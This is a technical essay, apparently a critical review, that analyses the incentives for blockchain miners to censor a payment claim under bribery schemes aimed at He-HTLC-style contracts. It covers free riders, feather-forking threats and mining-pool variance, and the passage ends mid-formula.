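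The error grows with the bribe. It is slight for large miners but reverses the answer for small ones. The first condition requires a bribe of 25 tokens a block for a 1% miner, but the second condition implies that this miner would have an expected loss of 94 tokens at that bribe. In this example, no miner with less than about 4.9% of the coalition's computing power could meet both conditions.

The second condition as written can fail, although Awathare argues that it always holds because the contract pays out only if the seizing miner has something left after paying the others. A miner can have something left when it wins and still fail the condition. With bribes of 25 tokens, the 1% miner would keep about 300 of the 400 tokens if it won. But the formula values its 1% chance of the deposit at 4 tokens, then subtracts almost all the bribes as if the miner paid them whether or not it won.

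With the formula corrected, the attack is more attractive to small miners than the paper suggests. The 1% miner can expect 4 tokens regardless of the size of the bribe, compared with a fee of 1 token.

The formula also overstates a member's expected prize when some miners stay out of the coalition. It uses the ratio λ_i ÷ λ_C, which is the member's chance of finding the deciding block, given that some member finds it. For a miner with 10% of the network's computing power in a coalition that has 50%, the ratio is 20%, which gives an expected prize of 80 tokens. But half the time an outsider finds the deciding block and can seize the deposit, so the member's real chance is 10% and its expected prize is 40 tokens. The bribes still cancel, because an outsider has locked no deposit from which the contract could pay bribes.

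If everyone censors, a passive miner can thus expect the same λ_i × V as a member, without locking up 400 tokens or paying contract fees. Awathare accepts that a miner can carry out the attack alone and gives steadier income as the reason to collude.

The bribes can still change what a very small miner does with a block. A miner with 0.1% of the computing power has an expected prize of only 0.4 tokens, so without a bribe it would include Alice's claim and take the 1-token fee. Suppose it finds the first block in the window and registers it for a bribe. If everyone else cooperates and the attack succeeds, its expected income is now

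λ_i × V + (1 − λ_i) × b

or about 2.4 tokens, which is more than the fee. Before anyone has found a block, the bribes are worth nothing on average. Once a miner has found one, it is owed money by whoever seizes the deposit, and it loses that money if it lets the claim through. Bribes can therefore bring in miners whose own chance at the deposit is too small to keep them waiting.

### How small is the smallest miner?

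Awathare supports the condition for acting alone with figures from when Ethereum used proof of work. The paper reports that fees were less than 0.01% of a transaction's value and that the smallest of the top 50 miners had a "mining power of 0.015". It concludes that even this miner would gain by waiting. It doesn't specify whether 0.015 is a fraction (1.5%) or a percentage.

The figure for the smallest miner's share must mean 0.015%, not 1.5%. *Renoir*, by Awathare, Das and colleagues, is the work cited for the figure, and it puts the top 50 miners' combined share at 99.98% and the largest miner's at about 33%. If the smallest of the 50 had 1.5%, the 49 miners below the largest would have at least 73.5% between them, bringing the total to at least 106.5%.

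With a fee of 0.01%, Alice would pay 0.1 tokens on a payment of 1,000. The smallest miner's expected prize depends on how much collateral Bob has locked up:

| Bob's collateral | Expected prize with a 1.5% share | Expected prize with a 0.015% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 15 | 0.15 |
| 400 tokens | 6 | 0.06 |
| 100 tokens | 1.5 | 0.015 |

If the smallest miner's share were 1.5%, waiting would be worth more than the 0.1-token fee in every row. At 0.015%, this is true only in the first row, and it requires collateral of more than two thirds of the payment. Low collateral is one of He-HTLC's main advantages, so the condition fails for the smallest miner in many of the contracts people would want to use.

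The fee estimate also favors the attack. Fees depend mostly on how much space or computation a transaction needs and hardly at all on the amount sent. In the recent block described earlier, an average Bitcoin payment earned the miner a fee of roughly $2.50, which is 0.01% of $25,000. On a payment of $1,000 with $400 of collateral, any miner with less than about 0.6% of the computing power would gain more from that fee than from waiting.

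None of this protects Alice much, since a miner that small will rarely find one of the four blocks. The threshold would matter if many miners fell below it and together had a substantial share, but the smallest miner's size isn't enough to establish that. Even then, a bribe of 2 tokens might persuade them to wait. The correction refutes the claim that every miner in the top 50 gains by waiting without a bribe, but it doesn't change the large miners' incentives.

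### Would Bob reveal his secret?

Everything so far depends on Awathare's assumption that Bob goes ahead with his refund whenever Alice's claim is missing from the chain, even if he can see it in the mempool. In Wadhwa and colleagues' safety proof, Bob keeps his secret in that case because revealing it would earn him at most 399 tokens, through a deal with the miner, while waiting earns him 400. The two papers differ only on whether Bob would give miners the secret, not on what miners would do with it.

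If Bob stays silent, the miners have gained nothing by censoring Alice's claim for four blocks, and one of them will eventually include it to collect its fee. Miners who are sure that Bob has seen the claim can predict this and include it immediately.

They may not be sure, and the deposit is so much larger than the fee that a small chance of a mistake could be enough. If Bob reveals his secret with probability q, the condition for acting alone becomes

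q × λ_i × V > f

For a miner with 25% of the computing power, q only has to be a little over 1%, provided the others censor as well. For a miner with 1%, q has to be over 25%.

Awathare and colleagues, who were studying how to speed up the checking of new blocks, collected data that help show how likely Bob is to miss a claim that Alice has broadcast. For a week in October 2019, they connected ten monitoring nodes to about 2,000 others on the Ethereum network. A new transaction typically reached 95% of the connected nodes within a fraction of a second. They also estimated that, for more than three quarters of blocks, a node had already run transactions that made up at least 80% of the block's computing work before the block arrived. Nodes far apart were evidently receiving much the same transactions.

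A single connection was less dependable. When Awathare and colleagues tested their method, ten of their own nodes each failed to pass on about 10% of transactions to an eleventh, because a node drops transactions when its queue for a neighbour is full. If Bob's node had only one neighbour, it might well miss Alice's claim. With two neighbours that drop transactions independently, the chance would fall to about 1%, and nodes normally have more than two.

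Bob also has plenty of time. Four blocks take about 40 minutes on Bitcoin, and Alice can broadcast her claim again if nothing happens. In a swap, he should be watching for her secret anyway, because he needs it to collect her coins. If Bob runs an ordinary node and stays online, he will probably see the claim, and the attack will probably fail.

The danger is greater if Bob leaves the decision to software. A wallet that reads only the blockchain and automatically requests a refund at the deadline would behave as Awathare assumes. A node that had been offline and not yet caught up with the mempool would do the same. Miners can't tell from the contract what software Bob uses, but if one such wallet were popular, they might reasonably expect a good share of payers to reveal their secrets.

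Alice could also unintentionally hide her claim from Bob by sending it directly to a miner. Wadhwa and colleagues report that in 2021 miners with 99.9% of Ethereum's computing power began using private relay services, which deliver transactions to miners without showing them to the whole network. If the miner who received Alice's claim withheld it, Bob could not know that she had revealed her secret and would ask for his refund in good faith. With an eight-block wait before the refund, a miner with 25% of the computing power would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one block in time to seize the collateral. It would not need to bribe the other miners, since they would never have seen the claim. Alice can prevent this by broadcasting her claim well before the deadline, which gives Bob a chance to see it.

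## How many miners must join, and what keeps them in?

The attack on He-HTLC fails if any miner includes Alice's claim in a block before the deadline. Colluding miners who only leave the claim out of their own blocks therefore need almost all of the network's computing power. A majority is enough only if it also orphans blocks that contain the claim, which is riskier and easier for others to detect.

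### One miner can end the censorship

If the miners who would include the claim together have a share h of the computing power, each block comes from someone else with probability 1 − h, so the claim stays out of n blocks in a row with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. If the only miner who refuses to take part has 2% of the computing power, the censorship has a 92% chance of lasting four blocks but only a 5% chance of lasting 144 blocks, about a day on Bitcoin.

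| Hash share of the miners who refuse | Claim stays out for 4 blocks | For 36 blocks | For 144 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 96% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 98% | 83% | 49% |
| 2% | 92% | 48% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 16% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 41% | 0.03% | practically 0 |

*Censorship attacks*, a textbook chapter on the game theory of mining, says that simply declining to process a payment is the least effective way to censor it. Naumenko (2023), in *Costless bribes against time-sensitive protocols*, considers a case in which at least 95% of the computing power is open to bribes. Even then, the other 5% would almost certainly process a claim made a day before its deadline. Tsabary and colleagues observed that many nodes on Lightning, Bitcoin's main payment channel network, use timeouts of a day.

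### Waiting pays only if others wait

Suppose a miner is filling a block and k more blocks must pass before the deadline. It can include Alice's claim and earn the fee, or leave the claim out and hope to seize the deposit. Leaving it out is better if

λ_i × V × (1 − h)ᵏ > f

Here λ_i × V is what the miner can expect to receive if the censorship succeeds, and (1 − h)ᵏ is the chance that nobody includes the claim in the rest of the window.

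If a miner with 2% of the computing power refuses to censor and 143 blocks remain, a 25% miner's expected prize from the 400-token deposit falls from 100 tokens to 5.6, which is still more than the 1-token fee. A 1% miner can expect only 0.2 tokens, so it should take the fee, which makes the censorship less likely to succeed for everyone else. If miners of that size together hold another 10% of the computing power, the claim has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being kept out for the first half of the day, so the 25% miner should take the fee too.

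Waiting becomes more attractive as the deadline approaches. With 68 or fewer blocks left and only the 2% miner refusing, even the 1% miner should wait. Small miners therefore protect Alice most if she claims early.

Censoring is best only for a miner who expects others to censor, so it is not a dominant strategy. Some papers use the term anyway. In *Suborn Channels*, Avarikioti and Thyfronitis Litos (2022) apply it to waiting for a large fee like the one Bob attaches to his refund. In their proof, they reason backwards from the deadline, as Tsabary and colleagues do in theirs.

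At each step, a miner's best choice doesn't depend on what the others are doing at that moment, but it does depend on everyone censoring in all later blocks. The proof therefore shows that there is only one equilibrium if every miner is large enough and reasons this way. In a July 2020 debate on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, Tsabary and colleagues described their result as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of plans that nobody would want to change at any point in the game.

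In that idealised world, miners need no agreement to censor the claim. If they all announced that they would include it, none could gain by censoring alone. But the announcement would not be credible, because whoever found the last block before the deadline would rather leave the claim out and wait for the deposit, and everyone could predict that.

Real miners have a coordination problem because they can't be sure the others think so far ahead. A "myopic" miner fills each block with the transactions that pay most now. David Harding, a Bitcoin developer, suggested in an exchange with Nadahalli (2020) that if the timeout is long, bribery is unlikely to succeed when myopic miners control even a small amount of computing power. At the time, nearly all nodes ran software that chose transactions this way by default.

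Miners who look ahead can also have good reason to include the claim. Suppose miners below the 0.25% threshold, who gain more from the fee than from waiting, together have 5% of the computing power. A miner with 30% can expect 120 tokens from a successful attack, but it should wait only if 93 or fewer blocks remain before the deadline. If Alice broadcasts her claim more than about 15 and a half hours before the deadline, whoever finds the next block should include it. This agrees with a result, which Avarikioti and Thyfronitis Litos attribute to Khabbazian and colleagues, that a bribe too small for the weakest miners cannot succeed if the timelock is long enough.

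### Small miners need a large prize

For a single prize at the end to persuade every miner to wait, it has to satisfy

V > f ÷ λ_min

where λ_min is the smallest miner's hash share. If that miner has 0.1% of the computing power, the prize must exceed 1,000 tokens. The length of the window makes no difference, as Avarikioti and Thyfronitis Litos note about their own version of the formula. They extend the earlier result of Tsabary and colleagues to blocks with many transactions and to contracts that do not use a secret. For a Lightning channel, with a smallest miner of 2%, an ordinary fee of 1 token and a forgone fee of 1 token, their formula implies that a cheater can afford the bribe if cheating brings in more than 52 tokens.

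If the briber pays for each censored block, the size of the miner doesn't matter. If success is certain, each bribe only has to be slightly larger than the fee f, so censoring n blocks costs just over n × f.

| Smallest miner's hash share | Single prize at the end | Per-block payments, 4 blocks | Per-block payments, 144 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4 | 144 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4 | 144 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 4 | 144 |

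Per-block payments are cheaper if the window is shorter than 1 ÷ λ_min blocks, where λ_min is the smallest miner's share of the hash power. If that share is 0.1%, the threshold is 1,000 blocks, or about a week.

The result for a single prize depends heavily on the share of computing power assumed for the smallest miner. Tsabary and colleagues considered 1% low enough, according to the He-HTLC researchers' post on Decentralized Thoughts. Avarikioti and Thyfronitis Litos use 2%, a figure from Khabbazian and colleagues. Avarikioti and colleagues, in their work on combining bribes with forks, estimate that Bitcoin's weakest miner has about one trillionth of the computing power. At that share, the formula taken literally would require a prize of a trillion tokens to overcome a 1-token fee.

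Nobody would pay a bribe large enough to win over a miner who will probably never find a block. A briber can choose a cutoff and ignore every miner below it, so the ignored miners' combined share of computing power matters more than the size of the smallest miner. If miners below 1% have 0.5% of the computing power in total, a prize of just over 100 tokens still has about an even chance of keeping the claim out for a day. The chance is lower if miners just above the cutoff account for the risk of failure. Avarikioti and Thyfronitis Litos leave bribes too small for the weakest miner to future work, although a sensible briber would probably start with one.

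### Making promises credible

Miners won't give up a fee for a promise that the briber can break. Bribery schemes therefore put the money in escrow, usually in a contract that pays out automatically. Avarikioti and Thyfronitis Litos describe three such schemes by Winzer and colleagues for censoring a payment. One pays every miner if the censorship succeeds, another pays whoever finds each block while the payment stays off the chain, and a third pays a large miner to threaten the rest. They consider the third the cheapest, but it requires a miner willing to commit publicly to an attack.

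Paying bribes only if the attack succeeds shifts the risk of failure from the briber to the miners. Suppose a miner with 2% of the hash power refuses to censor during a 144-block window. A miner who finds the first block then has about a 1 in 18 chance of collecting the bribe, so the bribe must be about 18 tokens to make up for losing a fee of 1 token. Bribes for later blocks can be smaller because the attack has less time left to fail. If each bribe is just large enough, the total is about 850 tokens, more than twice the deposit of 400. If the miners who refuse have only 0.5% of the hash power, the total is about 211 tokens, which the deposit can cover.

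Conditional bribes cost the briber no less on average. If the 2% miner refuses, a briber who pays 1 token for each censored block, even if the attempt later fails, spends 46 tokens on average. Promising 850 tokens with a 5.45% chance of having to pay also costs 46 on average. The conditional bribe avoids payment for a failed attempt but requires much more money in escrow.

Naumenko doubts that even an escrowed bribe would work if miners distrust one another. If the bribe becomes available just one block after a miner gives up Alice's fee, another miner may collect it, so Naumenko concludes that refusing the bribe is rational. But a miner with 25% of the computing power has a one-in-four chance of finding the next block, so a delayed bribe of 100 tokens is worth 25 tokens to it on average. Naumenko's conclusion assumes that miners prefer an immediate gain to a long joint plan, and Naumenko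 says the game theory behind this still needs work. A contract that divided the bribe according to miners' past blocks might also overcome the distrust.

In the contract described by Awathare, deposits guarantee that the winner pays the bribes, but they don't punish a member who includes Alice's claim.

*Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a contract that rewards miners for joining an attack and penalizes those who then disobey. Its example is double-spending, in which an attacker reverses a payment and spends the coins again. The attacker puts the reward in a contract on another blockchain, and each miner who joins adds a deposit. The contract instructs members to mine normally until they have enough computing power between them, then instructs them to attack. If too few miners join, the deposits are returned. Members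 who disobey lose their deposits, and those who obey share the reward if the attack succeeds.

This removes the risk of being the first to join. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under the contract, a miner never earns less by switching from honest mining to membership. For double-spending, the contract can wait until a little over half of the computing power has joined. To censor a claim for a day without orphaning any blocks, it would have to wait for perhaps 99.5%. The deposits could be small, because a member gains only 1 token by including Alice's claim, and the prospect of losing more than that would deter it.

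The contract also needs a way to identify members who disobey. Zhang and colleagues assume a perfectly reliable source of information about the blockchain under attack. But proof-of-work miners don't have to sign their blocks, so a member could mine a block anonymously, include the claim and blame an outsider. The pseudonymous developer ZmnSCPxj argued in the 2020 debate that anonymity is the point of Bitcoin mining, and that a system able to punish disobedient miners would be a centralised cartel that made bitcoins worthless. ZmnSCPxj conceded that most miners identify themselves in their blocks. This makes them easier to police than the argument suggests, although a miner planning to cheat could stop identifying itself.

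In the same debate, Nadav Ivgi pointed out that Bob could offer his bribe privately to selected miners, but they would then be less confident that enough others had received it. A public offer reassures miners but also warns Alice, who can raise her fee.

ZmnSCPxj also expected miners to discount bribes paid later, because their share of the network shrinks as it grows. Tsabary and colleagues replied that little changes within a day. The difficulty increase of November 2026 supports them, since it reduced a miner's expected income by only about half a percent a day when spread over the roughly two weeks between adjustments.

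### Free riders

A miner who stays out of Awathare's contract can still seize the deposit, without owing anyone a bribe. A miner also needs no partners to delay Alice's claim in case Bob reveals his secret. Bastien Teinturier warned in the 2020 debate, before Awathare's paper, that MAD-HTLC gave miners an "unhealthy incentive" to do this.

Free riders weaken the bribes for everyone else. If members have only half of the computing power, an outsider wins the deposit half the time and the bribes go unpaid. A small miner that joined for the bribes would then need a bribe of more than 2 tokens per block to make up for a fee of 1 token. In general, the bribe must exceed f ÷ λ_C, where λ_C is the coalition's share of the computing power, even if nobody includes the claim.

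Members and free riders have the same expected income, so if enough others join, a large miner would prefer to stay out and avoid the cost of the deposit. If all the large miners stayed out, nobody would back the bribes that keep small miners from including the claim.

However, a miner saves very little by staying out. At 5% interest a year, locking up 400 tokens for a day costs about 0.05 tokens, while a miner with 25% of the computing power can expect 100 tokens from a successful attack. That miner should join if it thinks the attack will fail without its help.

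A miner with 25% of the computing power might even pay for the bribes alone. Suppose the miners too small to wait have 5% of the computing power, so they find about seven of the day's 144 blocks. Paying them just over 1 token per block would cost about seven tokens and turn an almost certain failure into a likely success. But if the 25% miner can't tell them apart from miners who would wait anyway, it has to pay for every block it doesn't find itself. That costs about 108 tokens over a day, which is more than its expected prize, but only 3 tokens over a four-block window. Over a day, the members therefore have to share the cost, or the payer has to know exactly whom to bribe.

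### Threatening to orphan a block

Small miners may also leave out the claim if including it puts their blocks at risk. Andrew Miller proposed a tactic called feather-forking, in which a miner announces that it will try to orphan any block containing a certain payment. When such a block appears, the miner builds on the block before it, but gives up if its branch falls too far behind. A miner with less than half of the computing power will lose most of these races, but the threat may be enough to make others leave the payment out.

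*Censorship attacks* gives the example of a pool with 25% of the computing power. If another miner includes a payment the pool has forbidden, the pool has a 1 in 16 chance of finding the next two blocks and overtaking that miner's block immediately. The pool may also catch up later if it keeps trying, so a miner should include the payment only if the fee exceeds at least a sixteenth of the block reward. At the subsidy and price of late November 2026, the minimum fee is roughly $11,700 for this pool and $16,800 for one with 30%.

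The threat works on small miners as well as large ones because any miner who finds a block risks losing the same reward. By contrast, a prize at the end of the window is worth less to a miner with a smaller share of the hash power.

*Censorship attacks* also models a censor that gives up once it is four blocks behind, and two other pools that can either ignore the censor or comply by leaving the payment out and siding with the censor when the branches are tied. If the censor has 20% of the computing power and the fee is 0.1% of a block reward, each pool loses about 13% of ten minutes' expected income if both ignore the censor and 6% if both comply. Complying is better whatever the other pool does. But the difference between these losses is only 7% of ten minutes' income, or 42 seconds of mining, which the chapter incorrectly gives as four minutes. If the censor has 5% of the computing power,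 the pools are almost indifferent between the two responses.

With a fee of 16% of the block reward, about $30,000 at the November price, both pools should now ignore a threat from a censor with 20%. If the censor has 25%, there are two equilibria: both pools comply, or both resist. The chapter compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only together, and each would rather hunt hares if the others might not turn up. The model includes only complying and resisting, so a pool might do better with a third response.

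But the censor may not carry out its threat, because once another miner has included the payment, trying to orphan that block usually wastes electricity on a losing branch. The collateral in Avarikioti and colleagues' scheme gives the bribed miner a reason to try anyway, since it loses that money if Alice's claim stays in the chain.

They estimate the necessary collateral at the miner's hash share times the block reward, which is what the miner expects to earn from one block of normal mining. For a 20% miner, that is now about 0.6 BTC, or $37,000. Bitcoin can't enforce this arrangement by itself, so a group of other parties must sign the transaction that returns the collateral. If enough of them collude with the miner to return it early, the threat becomes less credible.

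Their model assumes that miners only try to orphan the latest block, and that one miner has at least 20% of the computing power. The second assumption is realistic for Bitcoin's pools. But a pool that locked up the collateral would reveal the attack to its own members, who could leave. Avarikioti and Thyfronitis Litos similarly note that a miner risks nothing by ignoring a payment, whereas attempts to fork the chain are often visible and can damage the miner's reputation.

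### Why many small miners may be cheaper to corrupt

In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman (2023) studies attacks that bribe a majority of miners to rewrite past blocks, which could make the coins worthless. Newman argues that a network of small miners can be cheaper to corrupt, because large miners have more to lose if the currency is ruined.

The economist Eric Budish had estimated the cost by assuming that a briber would have to compensate miners for all the future income they would lose. Newman points out that a miner only needs compensation for the extra damage that its own participation causes. Let W be the value of all future mining. A miner with hash share λ_i would lose λ_i × W if the attack succeeded, but by joining, it raises the chance of success by only about λ_i. Its own expected loss from joining is therefore roughly

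λ_i² × W

These losses add up to 10% of W if ten miners have 10% each, but to only 0.1% of W if a thousand miners have 0.1% each. A small miner who is sure the attack will succeed anyway loses almost nothing by joining.

Newman applies this to rewriting 150 blocks of Bitcoin, about a day's worth, when miners with 40% of the computing power refuse all bribes and each of the others has at most 5%. The briber compensates miners who join for the block rewards they give up and adds a premium that rises when a single block could decide the race. The expected cost is at most 12,200 BTC, or $310 million at the time, compared with about a million BTC under Budish's approach. In the worst case, though, the briber would owe 2.35 million BTC, or $60 billion, and miners would need to trust the briber to pay that much. Newman suggests that the briber might insure against the worst case, but it seems hard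 to find an insurer who would cover it.

Keeping one payment out through passive censorship takes a larger share of the computing power than Newman's attack, which can succeed while 40% resists it. If 40% resisted the censorship, it would end within a few blocks. A miner who finds a block and leaves out Alice's payment loses her 1-token fee, whether it has 30% of the computing power or 0.01%. Splitting large miners into many small ones therefore leaves the cost of per-block bribes unchanged and makes a single prize at the end far more expensive. It would make censorship cheaper only if miners' main worry were the damage to the currency.

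The problem Newman describes may persist even when miners concentrate into pools. The operator of a large pool decides what the pool does but may keep only about 1% of its profits. If the currency collapsed, the operator would bear a similarly small share of the pool's losses, so they might be as cheap to bribe as a much smaller miner.

### Coordinating through a public message

Miners may join without bribes if they fear being left out. *Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) describes a scheme in which a group with enough computing power ignores everyone else's blocks and keeps all the rewards. Someone starts it by posting a public message, such as a smart contract, that invites others to join and declare their computing power. Members are admitted in random order until the group is large enough, and latecomers are shut out.

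Suppose ten miners have 10% each and the group needs 60%. The miner who posts the message is certain of a place, so its share of the rewards rises from 10% to a sixth, or 16.7%. The other nine compete for five places. Each can expect 5/9 of a sixth, or 9.3%, which is less than the 10% it earned before. They still join, because a miner who stays out while the others join gets nothing. Yeo and Zhang call this a tragedy of the commons.

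Yeo and Zhang prove that joining and declaring one's true computing power is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They also call joining a dominant strategy, but that is too strong if some miners may lie, because a group that overstated its computing power could start the attack without a majority and lose its own blocks. They acknowledge that even a few false declarations could make rational miners distrust the scheme.

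Several of their assumptions fit proof of work poorly. They assume that the attack goes unnoticed and the currency keeps its price as long as fewer than a known number of participants are excluded. In the ten-miner example, the group would orphan around 40% of all blocks, compared with the normal rate of roughly 0.1%. Excluding a miner with 1% of the hash power would be harder to notice but would raise the others' income by only about 1%.

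The model also measures income per block, while miners pay for electricity by the hour. When a group with 60% of the computing power starts ignoring other miners' blocks, its members find no more blocks per day than before, and the chain slows to one block every 17 minutes. Their daily income rises only after the next difficulty adjustment, which could be more than three weeks away. Until then, the excluded miners have a strong incentive to alert others.

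Yeo and Zhang offer several reasons why nobody has observed such an attack. They think the most likely is that attackers exclude too few participants for anyone to notice. For proof of work, their other explanations seem more plausible: miners are not perfectly rational, and a public invitation is evidence against whoever posted it.

The same idea could apply to a single payment. Someone could publicly ask miners to ignore any block containing Alice's claim. If a majority expected the rest to comply, a small miner who included the claim would lose its whole block reward. The request would have the same effect as a bribe, but only if miners believed that others would comply. The BIP-110 supporters who split from Bitcoin in August 2026 had also published a rule for rejecting other miners' blocks, and almost no one followed them.

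## Does sharing the gains make a miner's income steadier?

Awathare argues that bribes make a miner's income steadier, by analogy with mining pools, whose members accept a slightly lower average income in return for regular payments. Pools smooth income very well because they split thousands of block rewards a year. A bribery contract splits a single deposit, and with bribes of 1 or 2 tokens over a four-block window, it barely smooths a miner's income.

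### Luck in ordinary mining

Bitcoin adds about 52,600 blocks a year, so a miner with 0.001% of the computing power finds an average of 0.53 blocks a year. At the late November 2026 price, a block brings in about $188,000, so this miner's income averages about $99,000 a year. But income in any one year is hard to predict, because the miner has a 59% chance of finding no block, a 31% chance of finding one and a 10% chance of finding more.

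These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which applies when there are a huge number of independent attempts and each has a tiny chance of success. If a miner expects to find m blocks, its chance of finding none is e^(−m). The variance of the number of blocks, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is also m. With a reward of R per block:

expected income = m × R

variance of income = m × R²

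standard deviation ÷ expected income = 1 ÷ √m

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far income typically differs from its average. For this miner it is 138% of expected income, or about $136,000.

Now suppose the miner joins a pool that has 10% of the network's computing power and supplies a fraction q of the pool's power, here one ten-thousandth. The pool finds m ÷ q blocks and the miner gets q × R from each. Its expected income is still m × R, but the variance is now

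(m ÷ q) × (q × R)² = q × m × R²

This result is from Rosenfeld's *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* (2011). The variance is 10,000 times smaller than in solo mining and the standard deviation 100 times smaller, so the miner's income typically varies by 1.4%, or about $1,400 a year. Rosenfeld adds that regular payments let a miner know its equipment is working, while a solo miner with no income can't tell whether it has a fault or just bad luck.

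### Who carries the pool's bad luck?

A pool can still have a bad week. Its payment scheme determines whether the members or the operator bear the loss.

| Scheme | What members receive | Who bears the pool's luck |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | A part of each block reward, based on the shares they sent in since the pool's previous block | Members |
| Pay-per-last-N-shares | A part of each block reward, based on the pool's last N shares | Members |
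| Pay-per-share | A fixed amount for every share, whether or not the pool finds a block | Operator |

Members can exploit the proportional scheme, though it seems the fairest. If the pool has collected twice the usual number of shares without finding a block, a new share is worth less than half its normal value. Rosenfeld calculated that members should leave once the count passes 43.5% of the average and come back after the next block. Members who stay throughout could lose up to 43% of their income to these "pool-hoppers".

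Pay-per-share removes this problem and nearly all the members' risk. If a share is a million times easier to find than a block, the 0.001% miner finds about 526,000 shares a year, and its income varies by only about 0.14%. Even easier shares would make income steadier still, but members and operators would then have to exchange more messages, as Jiang and Wu point out in *On Game-theoretic Computation Power Diversification in the Bitcoin Mining Network*.

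The operator needs a large reserve to take on this risk. If φ is the pool fee and δ is the chance of bankruptcy that the operator is willing to accept, Rosenfeld's formula is

reserve = R × ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ (2 × φ)

With a 2% fee and a 5% chance of bankruptcy, the operator needs about 75 block rewards, or $14 million at the November price. Albrecher, Finger and Goffard (2021), in *Blockchain mining in pools*, calculated about 23 block rewards for a pool with the same fee and risk and 10% of the computing power. But they considered a period averaging two weeks, while Rosenfeld's formula covers the pool's whole future.

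Roughgarden and Shikhelman prove in *Ignore the Extra Zeroes* that pay-per-share gives every member the lowest variance of any scheme that pays in proportion to computing power in the long run. Each share is equally good evidence of work, so paying more for some shares than for others only makes income more random. Pay-per-last-N-shares has the lowest variance if the pool can never pay money it has not yet earned, must distribute each reward immediately, can pay for a share only out of blocks found within the next N shares, and must ignore past rewards and blocks.

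In *Socially Optimal Mining Pools*, Fisch, Pass and Shelat (2017) favour paying more for shares that come shortly before a block. Their answer differs because they maximised members' total satisfaction with their income over time and excluded schemes that pay before the pool finds a block.

Miners can get steady income without all joining one giant pool. If a miner divides its power between two proportional pools, each with 5% of the network, its income is as steady as it would be in one pool with 10%. *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* (Cong, He and Li, 2019) makes this argument and also finds that larger pools charged higher fees and grew more slowly. Yet the five largest pools had 69% of Bitcoin's computing power in 2018, and *DECENT-BRM* (2024) reports that three pools had 59%.

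### How large a fee is worth paying?

A risk-averse miner will give up some expected income to reduce the variance. A common approximation values an uncertain income at its expected amount minus ½ × a × variance, where a measures the miner's risk aversion. The miner should therefore join a pool if

φ × expected income < ½ × a × variance removed

Awathare's appendix on solo and pool mining arrives at the same condition despite a sign error along the way. It uses the utility function −e^(−a × income), for which expected utility is approximately

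−e^(−a × expected income) × (1 + a² × variance ÷ 2)

The appendix has a minus sign in the brackets, which would make a risk-averse miner better off with more variance, but the final comparison has the correct signs.

In a large pool, nearly all the variance disappears. Substituting m × R for expected income and m × R² for the variance removed gives a simple limit on the fee:

φ < a × R ÷ 2

The number of blocks (m) cancels out, so the miner's size affects the highest acceptable fee only through its wealth. Cong and colleagues set a at 2 divided by the miner's wealth, which makes that fee roughly the block reward divided by the miner's wealth. This approximation fails for poor miners, so the table also gives the exact result for this utility function, 1 − (1 − e^(−a × R)) ÷ (a × R).

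| Miner's wealth | Highest acceptable fee, approximate | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 188% | 74% |
| $1 million | 19% | 17% |
| $10 million | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| $100 million | 0.19% | 0.19% |

*Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools* (Albrecher, Fouque and Goffard, 2025) gives 2.5% as a common pool fee. At that fee, joining a pool is worthwhile for miners with less than about $7.5 million.

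Pools charge far less than small miners would be willing to pay. Cong and colleagues considered a miner with $100,000 and one machine at early 2018 prices. Mining alone was so risky that the income was worth only 43% of its expected amount to this miner, so joining a large pool more than doubled the value of mining. The average pool fee that year, weighted by pool size, was 1.31%.

Miners don't keep all of this benefit, however, because steadier income attracts more machines, which raises the difficulty and lowers everyone's expected income. Cong and colleagues estimate that pools can multiply the computing power devoted to mining several times over.

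Joining a pool also can't make an unprofitable miner profitable; it would only make the losses more regular. Albrecher and colleagues describe a miner in France with 0.005% of Bitcoin's computing power, monthly costs of about €320,000 and monthly revenue of just over €50,000.

### Running out of money

Variance is an imperfect measure of risk because it treats an unexpectedly good month as just as undesirable as a bad one. The danger for a solo miner is that the money runs out before the next block arrives. Albrecher and Goffard (2020), in *On the profitability of selfish blockchain mining under consideration of ruin*, borrow a method from insurance to calculate this danger. If a miner has starting capital u and makes a profit on average, its chance of ever running out is

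e^(−θ × u)

where θ is the positive solution of

hourly cost × θ = blocks found per hour × (1 − e^(−R × θ))

Suppose the 0.001% miner's costs are 90% of its expected income, so it expects a profit of about $10,000 a year. Mining alone, it needs about $2 million in capital to keep its chance of ruin down to 10%. In a proportional pool with 10% of the network's computing power and a 2.5% fee, it needs only about $260, roughly one day's costs.

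Albrecher and Goffard also consider 100 miners who each have $10,000 and 1% of the network's computing power, at January 2020 prices. By their formula, a miner working alone has a 98% chance of eventually running out of money. If all 100 pool their computing power and capital, the chance falls to 14%.

Rich miners have less use for this protection. In the 2021 paper, Albrecher and colleagues looked at a miner with 0.1% of the network's computing power and a pay-per-share pool charging 2%. Over a period averaging two weeks, the miner gained by joining only if its capital was below about 1.26 block rewards, or a little under $300,000. Above that, the fee outweighed the value of the protection. The shares in this example were only ten times easier to find than a block, so a typical pool would offer better protection.

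Albrecher and Goffard found that a selfish miner, who temporarily withholds its blocks, is more likely to run out of money because it earns less until the difficulty adjusts. Miners who censor Alice's claim, however, still collect their block rewards and give up only her 1-token fee, so they have little need for bribes to stay solvent while they wait.

### Smoothing a seized deposit

Awathare's appendix covers only block rewards. The paper's analysis of the attack assumes that miners are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected income. Such miners have no reason to pay for steadier income. The paper doesn't calculate the variance of a miner's income from a seized deposit, but it can be calculated from the contract's rules.

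Suppose that every miner joins and censors, and that Bob reveals his secret. Each of the n blocks in the window is then worth b to its finder, and the deciding block is worth V − n × b, which is the deposit minus all the bribes, including any the finder owes itself. Miner i finds each block with probability λ_i, independently of the others. A block worth x therefore adds λ_i × (1 − λ_i) × x² to the variance of its income, and the total is

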